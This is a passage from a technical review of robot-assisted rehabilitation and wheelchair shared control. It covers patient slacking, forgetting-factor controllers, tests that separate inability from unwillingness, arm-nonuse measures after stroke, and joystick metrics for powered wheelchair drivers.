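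Slacking complicates this, because patients often let the robot do work they could do themselves. In *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009) describe people with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy when a stiff robot moved their legs than when therapists did. They also warn about robots that start helping only once the patient pushes, because a patient can push just hard enough to trigger the robot and then let it do the rest. Slacking needn't be deliberate, unlike some of the changes in strategy that Aronson and Short's players described. Healthy people also reduce their muscle force from one attempt to the next when their errors are small, apparently because the nervous system conserves effort.

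### A robot that lifted everyone's arm

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, measured slacking in 11 people with long-standing arm impairments from a stroke. Each wore a robotic arm support and followed a moving target on a screen. The controller added force wherever the hand strayed from the target, and gradually mapped the force the patient wasn't supplying at each position.

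In one test, the target moved back and forth 20 times between two points 30 cm apart. By the end, the robot was carrying nearly 100% of the arm's weight, whether the patient's impairment was mild or severe. The map meant to represent each patient's weakness had come to represent the weight of a limp arm.

Wolbrecht and colleagues then added a forgetting term, which steadily lowers the robot's force when errors are small. Patients did more of the lifting, and the robot's force varied linearly with their scores on a standard test of arm impairment. Errors grew but stayed under 2 cm. In another version of the test, patients relaxed for the first five movements and then joined in. With the forgetting term, the robot's force dropped once they started trying, and dropped further for more able patients. Without it, the force stayed high for everyone.

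### How forgetting divides the work

A simple model explains both results. Suppose the person and the robot each adjust their force after every attempt by the same kind of rule:

next force = f × last force + g × error

The forgetting factor, f, is the fraction of the last force that carries over, and g is the strength of the response to error. When the forces stop changing, the next force equals the last one, so

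force = g × error / (1 − f)

In other words, the error has to be just large enough to replace the force that each side drops between attempts. Both sides respond to the same error, so it cancels out when their forces are compared:

robot's share = [g_R / (1 − f_R)] / [g_R / (1 − f_R) + g_H / (1 − f_H)]

where R stands for the robot and H for the human. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, used an average human factor of 0.76, from earlier tests of healthy people walking on a treadmill. If both gains are equal and the robot's factor is 0.90, the ratio is 10 to 4.17, and the robot does 71% of the work. With a robot factor of 0.50, the ratio is 2 to 4.17, and the robot does 32%.

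A robot that only corrects errors has a factor of 1. It never gives up any force, so its force stops changing only when the error reaches zero. With no error to replenish it, the person's force then shrinks by 24% on every attempt. After ten attempts, 6% of it is left, and the robot has taken over the rest.

The table also shows how much error remains in this model. The model uses the average human gain of 0.80 newtons per centimetre of error for both sides, and a leg stiffness of 3 newtons per centimetre, also from the treadmill tests.

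| Robot's forgetting factor | Robot's share of the combined force | Error, compared with no robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32% | 80% |
| 0.76 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

A designer therefore can't get both full effort and perfect movement by adjusting this one number. Emken and colleagues chose a compromise by minimizing a weighted sum of squared error and squared robot force. This sets the robot's factor to the human's factor divided by (1 + λ × stiffness²), where λ is the penalty on the robot's force. Any positive penalty makes the robot's factor lower than the human's, so the robot has to reduce its force faster than the person. With their λ of 0.1, the formula gives a robot factor of 0.40.

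### Testing the model on a treadmill

Emken and colleagues tested this by giving ten healthy people a temporary "virtual impairment". A robot pushed one leg upward during each step with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, which made people step too high until they learned to push back. The robot could also help by cancelling part of its own push.

Four participants also tried a robot factor of 0.90. Once their steps had settled, the robot was cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the impairment. The simple model correctly predicts that the robot will do most of the work, but its 71% is well below the average of 92%, and it can't account for a robot that cancels more than the whole impairment. The comparison is rough because the measured percentages are shares of the impairment, not of the combined force, and because the real robot's rule had an extra term that anticipated the impairment.

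Differences between people may matter more. The human factor had a standard deviation of 0.21, so values of 0.55 and 0.97 are both within one standard deviation of the average. With a robot factor of 0.90 and equal gains, the robot would do 82% of the work for a person with a factor of 0.55 and 23% for a person with a factor of 0.97. A designer who sets the robot's factor from a group average could therefore get very different results from two people with the same strength.

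To find out what people had learned, the researchers switched off the virtual impairment without warning. Someone who has learned to push down against the impairment keeps doing so for a step or two and places the foot too low. The size of this after-effect shows how much of the correction the person was supplying. After-effects were significantly smaller after training with a robot factor of 0.90 than after practice without help, because the robot had made most of the correction. Step height alone would not have shown this, since every version of the help greatly reduced the initial errors in the participant whose steps the researchers plotted.

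With the lower factor that the formula recommends, the robot's help decreased but never reached zero, partly because the robot kept responding to ordinary variation between steps. The researchers then made the robot largely ignore errors within three standard deviations of a person's usual step height, or about 4 cm either way on average. Help then faded to zero for all ten people, returning briefly when a step strayed too far. Their after-effects did not differ significantly from those after practice without help. This design is more useful for estimating ability, because a person who keeps her errors within that range ends up doing the whole task alone.

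### When the robot's force measures ability

In the stroke study, the robot's force matched impairment scores closely enough to serve as a rough capability estimate, and it required no separate test session. But the formula for the robot's share depends on how quickly the person reduces her effort and how strongly she responds to errors, and has no term for strength. The robot's force therefore measures her current effort, which may be much less than she is capable of.

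One way to separate the two is to reduce the help again. Suppose an arm needs 40 newtons of lift, and ignore stiffness. With a robot factor of 0.90, the model predicts that the patient will supply about 12 newtons. If the designer lowers the factor to 0.50, she should supply about 27. If her force rises to that level, she was slacking before. If it stays at 12 and the arm sags, 12 newtons may be her limit or all she is willing to supply. She may also have got out of the habit of using an arm that can do more, as some people do after a stroke.

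How far the robot reduces its help therefore determines what the reduction can show. Wolbrecht and colleagues had pilot participants stay passive and increased the forgetting rate until the robot could no longer bring their arms to the target. They then used the highest rate at which it still could. This suited therapy because it let all 11 patients reach every target, including those with severe impairments. But a patient who did nothing would also have succeeded, so we can't tell a paralysed arm from a relaxed one by the robot's force. A faster rate would reveal more about patients with some strength, but those with very little would fail to reach the target.

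A drop in force between attempts isn't always slacking either. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2013) reviews a model that divides a patient's next voluntary effort into three parts: what she retains from the last attempt, what she gains from good performance, and how she responds to the robot's help. The model's developers fitted it to nine stroke survivors over ten training sessions. Only the least impaired showed significant slacking, perhaps because the others had little strength to hold back. The retention rate predicted how patients' arm scores changed over the three months after training. A controller that combines retention and slacking in one forgetting factor could treat a patient who loses her gains between attempts as if she were slacking.

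Reducing help may get more effort from someone who is slacking, but a patient with poor retention may need more practice at the same level of help. Casadio and colleagues note that clinical trials had never directly tested whether slacking slows recovery, and Wolbrecht and colleagues didn't test whether their controller improved recovery. The case for using forgetting terms to reveal effort is therefore stronger than the case for using them as treatment.

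### Removing help without warning

When help fades gradually, the robot observes assisted movement until the help is gone. It can instead remove all the help at once. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (Dalla Gasperina, Roveda and colleagues, 2021) describes an "active" mode in which the robot neither helps nor resists and serves as a measuring device. This gives cleaner data but can be hard on the patient. In the stroke study, patients tried each target only once without help because the task was too difficult to repeat.

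A catch trial removes the help for a single attempt, at an unpredictable moment, so the person can't prepare. Emken and colleagues spread about ten catch trials at random over the second hundred steps with help, and each one switched off both the help and the virtual impairment. A robot can't switch off a real impairment, so a catch trial on an assistive device removes only the help.

A single catch trial mostly measures what the person was already doing. In the simple model with a robot factor of 0.90, her force on the first attempt without help is 44% of the level she would eventually reach alone. If the help stays off, she reaches 72% on the second attempt, 86% on the third and 93% on the fourth. The first attempt is therefore a good test for slacking, though a worse test of ability than the fourth. These figures use the treadmill averages for healthy people, and somebody recovering from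 a stroke may adjust more slowly.

Catch trials can be especially misleading for steering. A driver who has learned to steer against her controller's pull will swerve when the pull suddenly disappears, so a good driver might fail the test because she has adapted well. A driver who had never noticed the pull would go straight. The controller should give the driver a few seconds to readjust before it starts scoring.

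Suddenly removing help can also cause injuries. Emken and colleagues had participants wear a harness to catch them if they fell, and used a level of force that hadn't made people stumble in earlier work. They chose an impairment that pushed the leg upward because a downward push could trip someone whenever the robot wasn't cancelling it. On a wheelchair, the equivalent precautions would be to run catch trials only at low speed on level ground, with room on both sides, and to leave the emergency stop active. The driver can agree to the trials in advance without knowing when each will happen, so that they still surprise her but don't deceive her.

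### Measuring effort with force sensors

A robot with force sensors can measure how hard a person is pushing without reducing its help. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) built a controller around this idea in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking*. They argue that in most assist-as-needed systems the robot compensates when a patient eases off, so the error stays small and the controller does not detect the drop in effort.

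The controller has two settings, each between 0 and 1. One scales the robot's force, and the other scales the effect of the user's push on the motion. Every hundredth of a second, the software predicts the next fifth of a second and chooses the settings that best balance accurate movement, reliance on the user's own push, and low robot force.

In the first experiment, one healthy participant traced a 12 cm-radius circle while following instructions to contribute too little, the right amount or too much. From the first condition to the second, the robot's setting fell from 0.68 to 0.43, the user's rose from 0.35 to 0.995, and the average error fell from 57 to 19 mm. The user's share of the force along the path rose from 10% to 88%, and it reached 100% in the third condition. The controller responds to how much the person contributes. However, Kim and colleagues multiply the user's push by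 the user's setting before calculating this share, so the measure they use to check the controller depends partly on the controller itself.

The second experiment compared this controller with a purely error-based one and with the forgetting controller from the stroke study. All three received the same artificial record of a user's push, which dropped to 45% of the required force for 10 of the 30 seconds. Over the whole run, the user's share was 0.28 with the new controller, 0.60 with the error-based controller and 0.54 with the forgetting one. The new controller's average error was 32 mm, about the same as the error-based controller's but worse than the forgetting controller's 22 mm.

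Kim and colleagues interpret the low share as a more explicit sign of reduced effort. But the other two controllers count the user's push in full, while the new one gives it less weight, which explains part of the gap. The force measurements alone also showed the drop to 45%. The sensor may therefore be more useful than the new control method for estimating what a user contributes.

The experiment also doesn't show that the controller would reduce slacking, since the effort in an artificial record can't increase when the help changes. A weak patient doing her best could produce the same 45% as a strong one who is slacking, and the controller would give either patient's push less weight. That would be a poor response to weakness, because the weak patient would have less influence over the movement despite already trying as hard as she could.

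### Withdrawing help from one skill at a time

Reducing all the help at once shows whether a person can do the whole task, but not which part she can't do. Srivastava and colleagues built a driving coach that assesses each skill separately by comparing laps with and without help. For each stretch of track, it subtracts the unassisted score from the assisted one, then weights the difference by how much that stretch involves each skill. During practice, it supplies 80% of the input to the two controls that the student isn't working on.

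The comparison worked less well when the controller supplied only 5% of the input during the assisted laps. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this may have frustrated students. A simpler explanation is that 5% help barely changes a lap, so ordinary variation can hide the difference. If so, a wheelchair controller would estimate its user's ability better from a few clear changes in help than from many slight ones.

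Every student drove the two unassisted laps before the two assisted ones, so some of the apparent benefit of help may have come from practice. Alternating assisted and unassisted laps would reduce this problem.

Students said practising with help on only two controls was more challenging than driving with help on all three, but they rated both about equally helpful. After practice, those who had received this coaching crossed lane lines or left the track 33.5 fewer times on average than at the start, compared with 3.4 fewer for those who had practised alone. A wheelchair could use the same approach by holding the speed steady while the driver steers through a doorway. If the driver still hits the frame, speed control is unlikely to be the cause. A driver who gets through may still struggle to manage speed and direction together.

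### Returning control when the user's input makes no sense

A robot may also reduce its help because it has misunderstood the goal. The robot that Zurek and colleagues designed, which returns control when β is low for every goal on its list, calculates each β as

β = (time steps × number of control directions) / (2 × extra cost)

The extra cost is how much worse the user's path is than the best path to that goal, assuming she finishes perfectly from where she is now. After ten time steps with two control directions, an extra cost of 2.5 gives β = 4, and one of 20 gives β = 0.5, which is low enough for her to get full control.

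Zurek and colleagues compared this rule with one based on the probability of the most likely goal, using a simulated robot arm that moved towards a goal that was not on its list. The probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to almost 1, so the probability-based rule would have taken all control away from the user. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the best of the listed goals can look certain even when it fits badly. Zurek and colleagues' rule would have left the user in full control throughout.

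Returning control also lets the robot record what the user does without help. Zurek and colleagues use this to teach the robot new goals. The robot asks for a few demonstrations and adds the goal it learns to its list. The same record could help to estimate ability. If the wheelchair driver goes smoothly and directly to the light switch once the controller stops helping, she was probably steering well all along, towards a goal that wasn't on the controller's list. If she keeps wavering in front of the doorway, poor control is the more likely explanation.

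Their robot doesn't make this distinction, so it could ask a driver with a tremor to demonstrate what she wants and then learn her wavering path as a new goal. A wheelchair controller could avoid this by returning control to her for a few seconds at low speed and adding a new goal only if her path became steadier without its help.

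## Can a probe tell inability from unwillingness?

If the controller asks the woman in the wheelchair to drive through a narrow doorway herself, and records only that the chair never got through, that result is evidence for both inability and unwillingness.

The controller's conclusion from a failed trial depends on which explanations it considers. In the supervised trial, the starting belief that the driver is able was 0.6, and the pass rates were 90% for an able driver and 20% for a struggling one. This example adds a 0.7 probability that she is willing to try and assumes that nobody passes without trying. If the controller assumes she tried, a failure lowers its belief that she is able to 0.16, as before. If it assumes she is able, its belief that she is willing falls to 0.19. If it allows for both explanations, its beliefs are 0.39 for able and 0.47 for willing, so it remains uncertain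 about both.

Repeating the request doesn't settle whether the user is unable or unwilling. Suppose she fails to get through ten times in a row, and her ability and willingness stay the same throughout. The controller's probability that she is willing falls to 0.09, but its probability that she is able rises back to 0.55. By then the controller assigns a high probability to her not trying, and failures without effort provide no evidence about her ability.

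Recording the joystick input as well as the result helps more. If the user steered at the door and missed, she tried, and the belief that she is able should fall to 0.16. If the joystick never moved, the belief should stay at 0.6 if able and struggling drivers decline equally often. But struggling drivers probably decline more often, because someone who expects to fail has a good reason to decline. If able drivers decline 20% of the time and struggling ones 60%, a refusal lowers the belief to 0.33. However, a controller is unlikely to know those rates for a new user.

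### A robot that assumes refusals are rare

In *Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction*, Sun, Cohn and Leonetti (2023) infer a person's abilities from the robot's own behaviour. Their robot uses reinforcement learning, so it tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earn higher rewards. The designer lists the abilities that each action requires of the person. For example, driving fast while guiding somebody requires that the person can walk fast. If driving fast keeps leaving the person behind, the rewards are low and the robot stops doing it. The method treats the actions the robot still takes after learning as evidence of the person's abilities.

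To use this evidence, the software needs to know how a well-trained robot would act with each kind of partner. Sun and colleagues therefore train it beforehand in simulation, with every combination of abilities. With a new partner, the software updates its belief after every ten actions:

new probability of a set of abilities ∝ old probability × product of the probabilities that the policy trained for that set would choose each action

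Suppose the robot reaches a closed door on a shortcut. Its trained policy asks a partner who can open doors to open it 90% of the time, and a partner who can't 5% of the time (these probabilities are illustrative). The robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that its partner can open doors, but it has learned to go the long way round with her. The policy goes round with probability 0.1 for a partner who can open doors and 0.95 for one who can't, so the robot's belief that she can falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.19), or about 0.30. Once this belief is below a threshold, the robot stops asking her to open any door, including doors it has never tried with her. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to learn this separately in each place.

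The formula has no term for what the person did. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the robot's action, so the transition probabilities are the same for every set of abilities and cancel out. Whether she opened the door matters only because it changes the rewards, and therefore what the robot does later. This method uses the most direct evidence available only indirectly, but it avoids the heavy computation of a full POMDP.

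A learning robot also takes some actions just to explore, and the software leaves these out of the capability update because they "would taint the capabilities". If the robot goes the long way round at random, that choice isn't evidence that its partner can't open doors. Exploration accounted for 40% to 80% of steps in the simulated tasks, so counting it would have distorted the estimates badly. The robot still learns from the rewards that follow an exploratory action, so the action can work as a probe. But its result affects the capability estimate only after it has changed what the robot does when it isn't exploring.

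Sun and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a simulated building, the robot led a person to a destination and estimated whether she could walk fast and open doors. In a simulated sorting task, it estimated whether its partner could tell red from orange and swap two objects. In a real scavenger hunt through six rooms, it estimated whether its partner could walk fast, recognise objects from far away, tell red from orange, and locate a hidden speaker by its sound. The partner answered the robot's questions on a phone, and the robot could trust the answer or search for itself.

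The scavenger hunt covered three combinations of abilities, with five trials of each and roughly 600 to 800 actions per trial. The average estimates fluctuated but ended up correct, and they were almost always on the right side of 0.5. This is encouraging because the method's policies came from simulation. But the partner could tell red from orange in all three combinations, so the real trials didn't test whether the method can detect the absence of that ability. If the estimates take several hundred actions to become correct, a user could also receive the wrong help for a long time.

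The method has no variable for willingness. In the simulated building, a partner who could open doors refused at random 5% of the time, and the model has no other kind of refusal. A controller that made the same assumption and counted refusals directly would treat a refusal as 20 times as likely from somebody who can't open doors as from somebody who can. One refusal would lower its belief that the partner can open doors from 0.8 to 0.17. If able partners actually refuse 40% of the time, that belief should fall only to 0.62.

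Confusing inability with unwillingness hardly matters for a robot that gives guided tours, because the longer route is better in either case. Sun and colleagues state that the robot doesn't try to identify the underlying condition. The distinction matters more for a wheelchair, because a driver who declined to steer on one tiring afternoon may want to steer the next morning, when the controller may have stopped prompting her.

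### A robot that assumes everyone is able

The opposite assumption underlies MICoBot, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*. This robot shares household jobs with a person and negotiates in speech over who does which step. It assumes that the person is fully competent at every step, so a refusal can only mean that they are unwilling or unavailable. A language model reads the conversation so far and estimates p, the probability that the person will agree to help. The robot then compares its own expected time for a step with

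cost of asking = α × the person's time / p

where α is how much more the person's time counts than the robot's, set to 10 in the real trials. Suppose a step takes the person 5 seconds and the robot 200. At p = 0.8, asking costs 62.5, so the robot asks. At p = 0.05, asking costs 1,000, so the robot does the step itself.

In one trial, the person rejected two requests in a row and the estimate fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. Remarks such as "thank you" raised it too.

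The explanation worked as a probe, intended or not. It gave the person a better reason to help without changing how hard the job was. Someone who had refused because they thought the robot could manage would now be more likely to agree, but someone who couldn't use scissors still couldn't. Agreeing after the explanation is therefore good evidence that the earlier refusal wasn't due to inability, and completing the step is stronger evidence. If the person had refused again, the robot would have learned nothing about the cause.

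Some refusals stem from neither inability nor unwillingness. In a conversation from the same set of trials, the robot asked a participant to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table, and the participant replied that there were none there. After some negotiation, the participant agreed to open the package if the robot fetched the scissors. A system that sorts every refusal into "can't" or "won't" would misclassify this one. The easiest remedy is for the robot to ask what the problem is.

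Across 18 participants and three jobs, negotiation raised the share of requests that people accepted from 55% to 86%. MICoBot finished 78% of jobs, against 28% for a robot run by a language model alone. Most of that gap came from MICoBot's better knowledge of what it couldn't do itself, and the estimate of willingness may have contributed little. In simulation, MICoBot finished 51 of 80 jobs with the estimate and 50 without it. The estimates were fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.11, but that error was measured against the share of requests the person had accepted so far. It therefore shows that p matched the person's past answers, which is easier than predicting the next one.

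MICoBot's assumption could harm a disabled user. Someone whose grip is too weak for scissors would refuse, hear an explanation of the robot's limits and then be asked again. Each refusal would lower the robot's estimate of her willingness. She would have to explain her disability to stop the requests, and the model has no variable to record that explanation.

### Tracking ability and engagement together

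A robot tutor can estimate both ability and willingness if it observes more than whether answers are right. *Personalized Robot Tutoring using the Assistive Tutor POMDP (AT-POMDP)* (Ramachandran, Sebo and Scassellati, 2019) describes a tutor for children practising long division. Its hidden state combines four levels of knowledge, two levels of engagement and the number of the child's current attempt. After each attempt, the tutor observes whether the answer was right and whether it was slow, medium or fast for that child. In data from an earlier study, children who were bored or guessing gave more unusually slow or fast answers.

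The speed of a wrong answer helps to distinguish ignorance from boredom. Suppose an engaged child who hasn't learned the method gives a fast wrong answer on 8% of attempts and a medium-speed wrong answer on 48%. For a child who knows more but is bored, the figures are 25% and 10%. A fast wrong answer then raises the odds of boredom over ignorance about threefold, while a medium-speed one raises the odds of ignorance over boredom nearly fivefold.

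The distinction matters because the tutor can respond differently to each case. It can give a child who lacks knowledge a hint, a worked example or a step-by-step tutorial, and it can offer a disengaged child a game of tic-tac-toe. The model also heavily penalises help before the first attempt at a problem, so the child normally tries each new problem unassisted, which gives the tutor a regular test of what the child can do.

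One child, Participant 12, got only 9.8% of attempts right. Over the five sessions, the tutor gave this child five breaks, each after a wrong answer that was faster than the child's average. These answers took 27 seconds on average, compared with 68 seconds for all the child's attempts. Two of the five attempts that followed a break were right (40%), which fits the idea that the child had been guessing, but five attempts is a small sample. Ramachandran and colleagues think the child was probably distracted because the problems were too hard. If so, low ability caused the low engagement, and a break treats only part of the problem.

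In the full study, 28 children had five sessions each. Those with the adaptive tutor gained 0.41 of the marks they could still have gained, against 0.08 for children whose tutor gave help in a fixed order. But the adaptive group started lower (0.30 against 0.44, not a statistically significant difference), and both groups finished at about the same level (0.53 and 0.54). The study compared whole tutoring policies, so it doesn't show that the engagement estimates were right.

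A wheelchair controller could use the timing of joystick movements in a similar way, as long as it compares each driver with herself. Fatigue would still be hard to classify because it can reduce a driver's ability and willingness at the same time.

### Free choice, then the affected arm only

Stroke researchers have a more direct method, which they developed because many people use an arm less than they could. *Combined Individual Experience and Accelerometry Measurement of Upper Limb Use* (Senadheera, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 52% of stroke survivors didn't use their affected hand for daily activities at home, although they had shown in the clinic that they could. This gap between ability and spontaneous use is called nonuse. One explanation, which Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer (2022) review in *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function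 Post-stroke*, is that failed attempts soon after the stroke teach people to avoid the arm, and they keep avoiding it after it has recovered.

*Quantifying Arm Non-use in Individuals Post-stroke* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2013) measured nonuse by having people reach for targets on a table, first with either arm and then with only the affected one. *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals* (Dennler, Cain and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to three dimensions. A robot arm holds a button at one of 100 points in front of a seated person, up to 30 cm away and 40 cm high. When the button lights up, the person has 3.1 seconds to press it. A second robot gives spoken instructions. The person may use either hand in the first phase and must use the affected one in the second. Each phase takes about 20 minutes.

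For any one target, the two phases can be read together like this.

| | Reaches it when required to use the affected arm | Misses it when required to use the affected arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the affected arm freely** | Can use the arm there, and does | Target near the limit of ability, or arm tired by the second phase |
| **Chose the other arm freely** | Can use the arm there, but didn't | Probably can't, if the person really tried |

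A single choice of hand means little, since people without a stroke also favour one hand. The ten such people in this study, all right-handed, used the right hand for 60% of the space and the left for 40%. Two stroke survivors each used the affected arm for 37% of the space. This was well below the usual 60% for the one whose right arm was affected, but close to the usual 40% for the one whose left arm was affected.

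The published score takes the chance of reaching each point when required and subtracts a measure of spontaneous use, which combines how often the person chooses the arm with how fast it moves. Scores ran up to 1.71, whereas a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Because it includes speed, the score mixes some impairment with choice, and a clinician who wants to separate them should compare the two phases directly.

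Fourteen stroke survivors took the test, most of them three times. Their scores had a correlation of 0.693 with an established clinical test of nonuse, and the reliability across sessions was 0.908. The correlation was 0.662 between the first and second sessions and 0.948 between the second and third, so Dennler and colleagues recommend a short practice session before the test. The 0.693 correlation is respectable, but some people could still rank quite differently on the two tests, which matters for a device that has to make decisions about individuals.

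### Why the covert test works only once

The clinical test, the Actual Amount of Use Test, has the same two parts, but the first works only if the person doesn't know what is being measured. A tester has the person do 14 everyday tasks, such as pulling out a chair or turning the pages of a book, while a hidden observer or camera records which arm they use. The tester then explains the test and asks them to repeat the tasks, using the affected arm as much as they can.

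The first half of the test is valid only if the person doesn't know about it. Someone who knows the tester is watching their weak arm may use that arm to do well or to please the tester, in which case the result shows what they can do rather than what they usually do. The tester can't make them forget, so the test can't track progress over months of therapy. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with consent, because explaining the test in advance spoils it.

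The reaching tests use time pressure instead. The person knows about the test but has little time to think about which arm would make a good impression. In *Measuring Habitual Arm Use Post-stroke With a Bilateral Time-Constrained Reaching Task* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018), 22 stroke survivors chose freely between arms under three time limits. Without a limit, they averaged 30.7 successful reaches out of 70 with the affected arm, and this number did not correlate significantly with the covert test (0.363). Under the tightest limit, which allowed about half a second once the hand had started moving, the average fell to 18.9 and the correlation rose to 0.829.

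This is good evidence that hurried choices resemble everyday ones. But the researchers counted only reaches that arrived in time, so a slow arm would score lower under pressure even if its owner chose it just as often. Everyone also did the unhurried condition first, and the arm may have been tired by the last condition. Dennler and colleagues allowed a more generous 3.1 seconds, which was enough for all their participants without a stroke to reach every target. The longer limit makes the test fairer to slow arms but leaves more time to think.

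### Nonuse without unwillingness

Somebody who can use an arm and doesn't may be acting out of habit rather than unwillingness. *Use of the Non-Paretic Arm Reflects a Habitual Behaviour in Chronic Stroke* (Sporn, Bonyadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by offering people points for using one arm or the other. Thirty stroke survivors made reaches of only 2 cm while a robotic frame supported both arms. Each arm had a target in front of it worth 10 or 20 points. When the affected arm's target was worth more, people who chose the other arm earned 10 fewer points.

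With unlimited time, participants made that mistake in about 2% of trials, so nearly all of them could use the affected arm for this task and were willing to when it was worth more. Under time pressure, they made it in about 22%. Carelessness alone would also have caused more mistakes when the other arm was worth more, but there was no significant increase. The other arm wasn't significantly faster either, which makes it less likely that people switched to save time. Habit explains this pattern better than inability or reluctance does, because the same people chose the affected arm almost every time when they had unlimited time.

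The increase in mistakes was not significantly related to the severity of impairment, although with 30 people a correlation of 0.31 is too large to dismiss. The task, a supported 2 cm reach, was also extremely easy. This suited the experiment because it removed most of the difficulty from the choice, but lifting a full kettle is much harder, and avoiding the weak arm can be sensible when a task is hard. In *Beyond Arm Capacity in Chronic Stroke*, Le Perf, Faity and colleagues contrast a model in which people use the affected arm wherever it can do the job with one in which they use whichever arm is more efficient. Under the second model, someone could use the affected arm much less than they are able to without having a habit of avoiding it.

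Researchers don't yet agree on who has the habit. In *Arm choice post-stroke is habitual rather than optimal*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2020) found habitual choice in people whose right arm was affected but not in those whose left arm was. Sporn and colleagues found no sign that the habit depended on which hand was dominant before the stroke.

A controller should respond differently to each cause. Someone who can't do a task needs help, and someone who doesn't want to do it can say so and still get help. Someone acting out of habit may want a reminder, and the best probe for them might be for the controller to pause and ask before taking over.

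### What a paired test needs

In a wheelchair, the controller's help takes the place of the stronger arm. For a couple of weeks, the driver could press a button whenever she wanted help at a doorway. In a later session, she would drive through the same doorways without the button. If she asked for help nine times out of ten when she had the button, but gets through nine times out of ten without it, she can drive through doorways and usually prefers not to. The phase with the button should come first, as the free phase did in the arm tests, because a session of driving alone could change what she chooses afterwards. Both phases should use the same doorways at the same time of day, since a change in either could also affect the results.

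The required phase must be safe for people who turn out to be unable to do the task. Dennler and colleagues accepted only people who could already reach 30 cm forward and 30 cm up without pain or help. A specialist watched every session, and the robot left its workspace once in more than 8,000 reaches. The entry requirement excluded people with the most severe impairments, so the study provides little evidence about them. Stroke survivors who can't reach the button run out of time, whereas a driver who can't steer through a doorway hits it. The required phase therefore needs the low speed and standby therapist used in the supervised trial.

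Consent is easier to obtain than for a covert test because telling the driver about both phases doesn't spoil them. Dennler and colleagues required a caregiver to witness consent if a participant scored low on a test of mental function, and participants said when they were ready to begin each phase. If a driver stops the required phase early, the controller should record that she stopped instead of counting it as a failure.

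The comparison also works only if she really tries in the required phase. A success shows that she can do the task, at least on that occasion, but a failure shows inability only if she tried. People can slack without knowing it, so asking her isn't enough. A therapist could repeat the test on another day, check the joystick record for signs of an attempt, or reward success more, as Sporn and colleagues did with points, without making the doorway any easier. If she then gets through, the earlier failure probably wasn't due to inability.

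Dennler and colleagues used a shoulder harness to stop participants from leaning towards the button, so that a success reflected the arm's ability and not the trunk's. A wheelchair test should similarly ensure that the controller isn't correcting the driver's path. The time limit is the only part of the arm test that a wheelchair test shouldn't copy, because hurrying a driver through a doorway adds danger and would make slow but capable drivers look unable.

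## How do powered wheelchairs estimate a driver's ability and share control?

A powered wheelchair can record much of its driver's performance without a special test. The joystick records her commands, range sensors measure how close she comes to the walls, and a clock times each manoeuvre. How much these measurements reveal about her skill depends heavily on the manoeuvre.

### Which measurements separate new and experienced drivers?

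*Assessment of Joystick control during the performance of powered wheelchair driving tasks* (Sorrento, Archambault and colleagues, 2011) compared 10 disabled people who drove a powered wheelchair every day with 13 people without impairments who had never driven one. A data logger counted a joystick movement each time the stick moved more than 5% of its full range away from the centre. Taking a corner with one long push counted as one movement, and each time the driver let go and started again added another.

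| Manoeuvre | Movements, new drivers | Movements, experienced drivers | Seconds, new drivers | Seconds, experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 5 m | 1.8 | 1.4 | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Turn 90° going forwards | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Turn 90° in reverse | 2.3 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| Turn 180° in place | 9.7 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Move sideways between two walls | 14.3 | 3.8 | 22.6 | 11.5 |
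| Go through a hinged door | 8.6 | 6.6 | 24.1 | 21.0 |

The movement counts differed significantly between experienced and new drivers only for turning in place and moving sideways, which both require precise steering in a small space. In the sideways task, the range within one standard deviation of the average was 1.5 to 6.1 movements for experienced drivers and 6.2 to 22.4 for new ones. A few attempts at moving sideways would therefore be good evidence of experience, but even many gentle forward turns would provide little. Times differed significantly for moving sideways and for both reversing tasks, although the difference for turning in reverse disappeared when the researchers left out everyone's first attempt.

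The hinged door did not separate the groups on either measure. Sorrento and colleagues suggest that the experienced drivers steered well but had trouble keeping their balance while reaching for the handle. An open doorway would test steering more directly.

The count can also miss shaking. If a driver's hand shakes while she holds the stick forward, the stick may never return to the centre, so the logger would record one movement. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how much the joystick's direction varied in any task, though this measure might seem a better way to detect shaking.

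These results concern experience, which is only part of capability. The experienced drivers did better in tight spaces even though they were older and had impairments, so practice matters. But they all managed a wheelchair every day already, and the study included no disabled drivers who were struggling, the group it is most important for a controller to identify.

Some evidence supports using smoothness as a sign of difficulty. In the robot arm study by Nejati Javaremi and Argall, people rated tasks as harder when the arm's path was less smooth. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65 for uninjured people and 0.47 for people with spinal cord injuries, so a designer who sets a threshold using uninjured volunteers may misjudge disabled users.

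Collisions matter most for safety, but they are too rare to measure skill efficiently. Suppose an able driver hits something twice per kilometre on average and a struggling driver six times. The able driver is then only 1.5 times as likely to travel 100 metres without a collision.

### What does a clinical skills test add?

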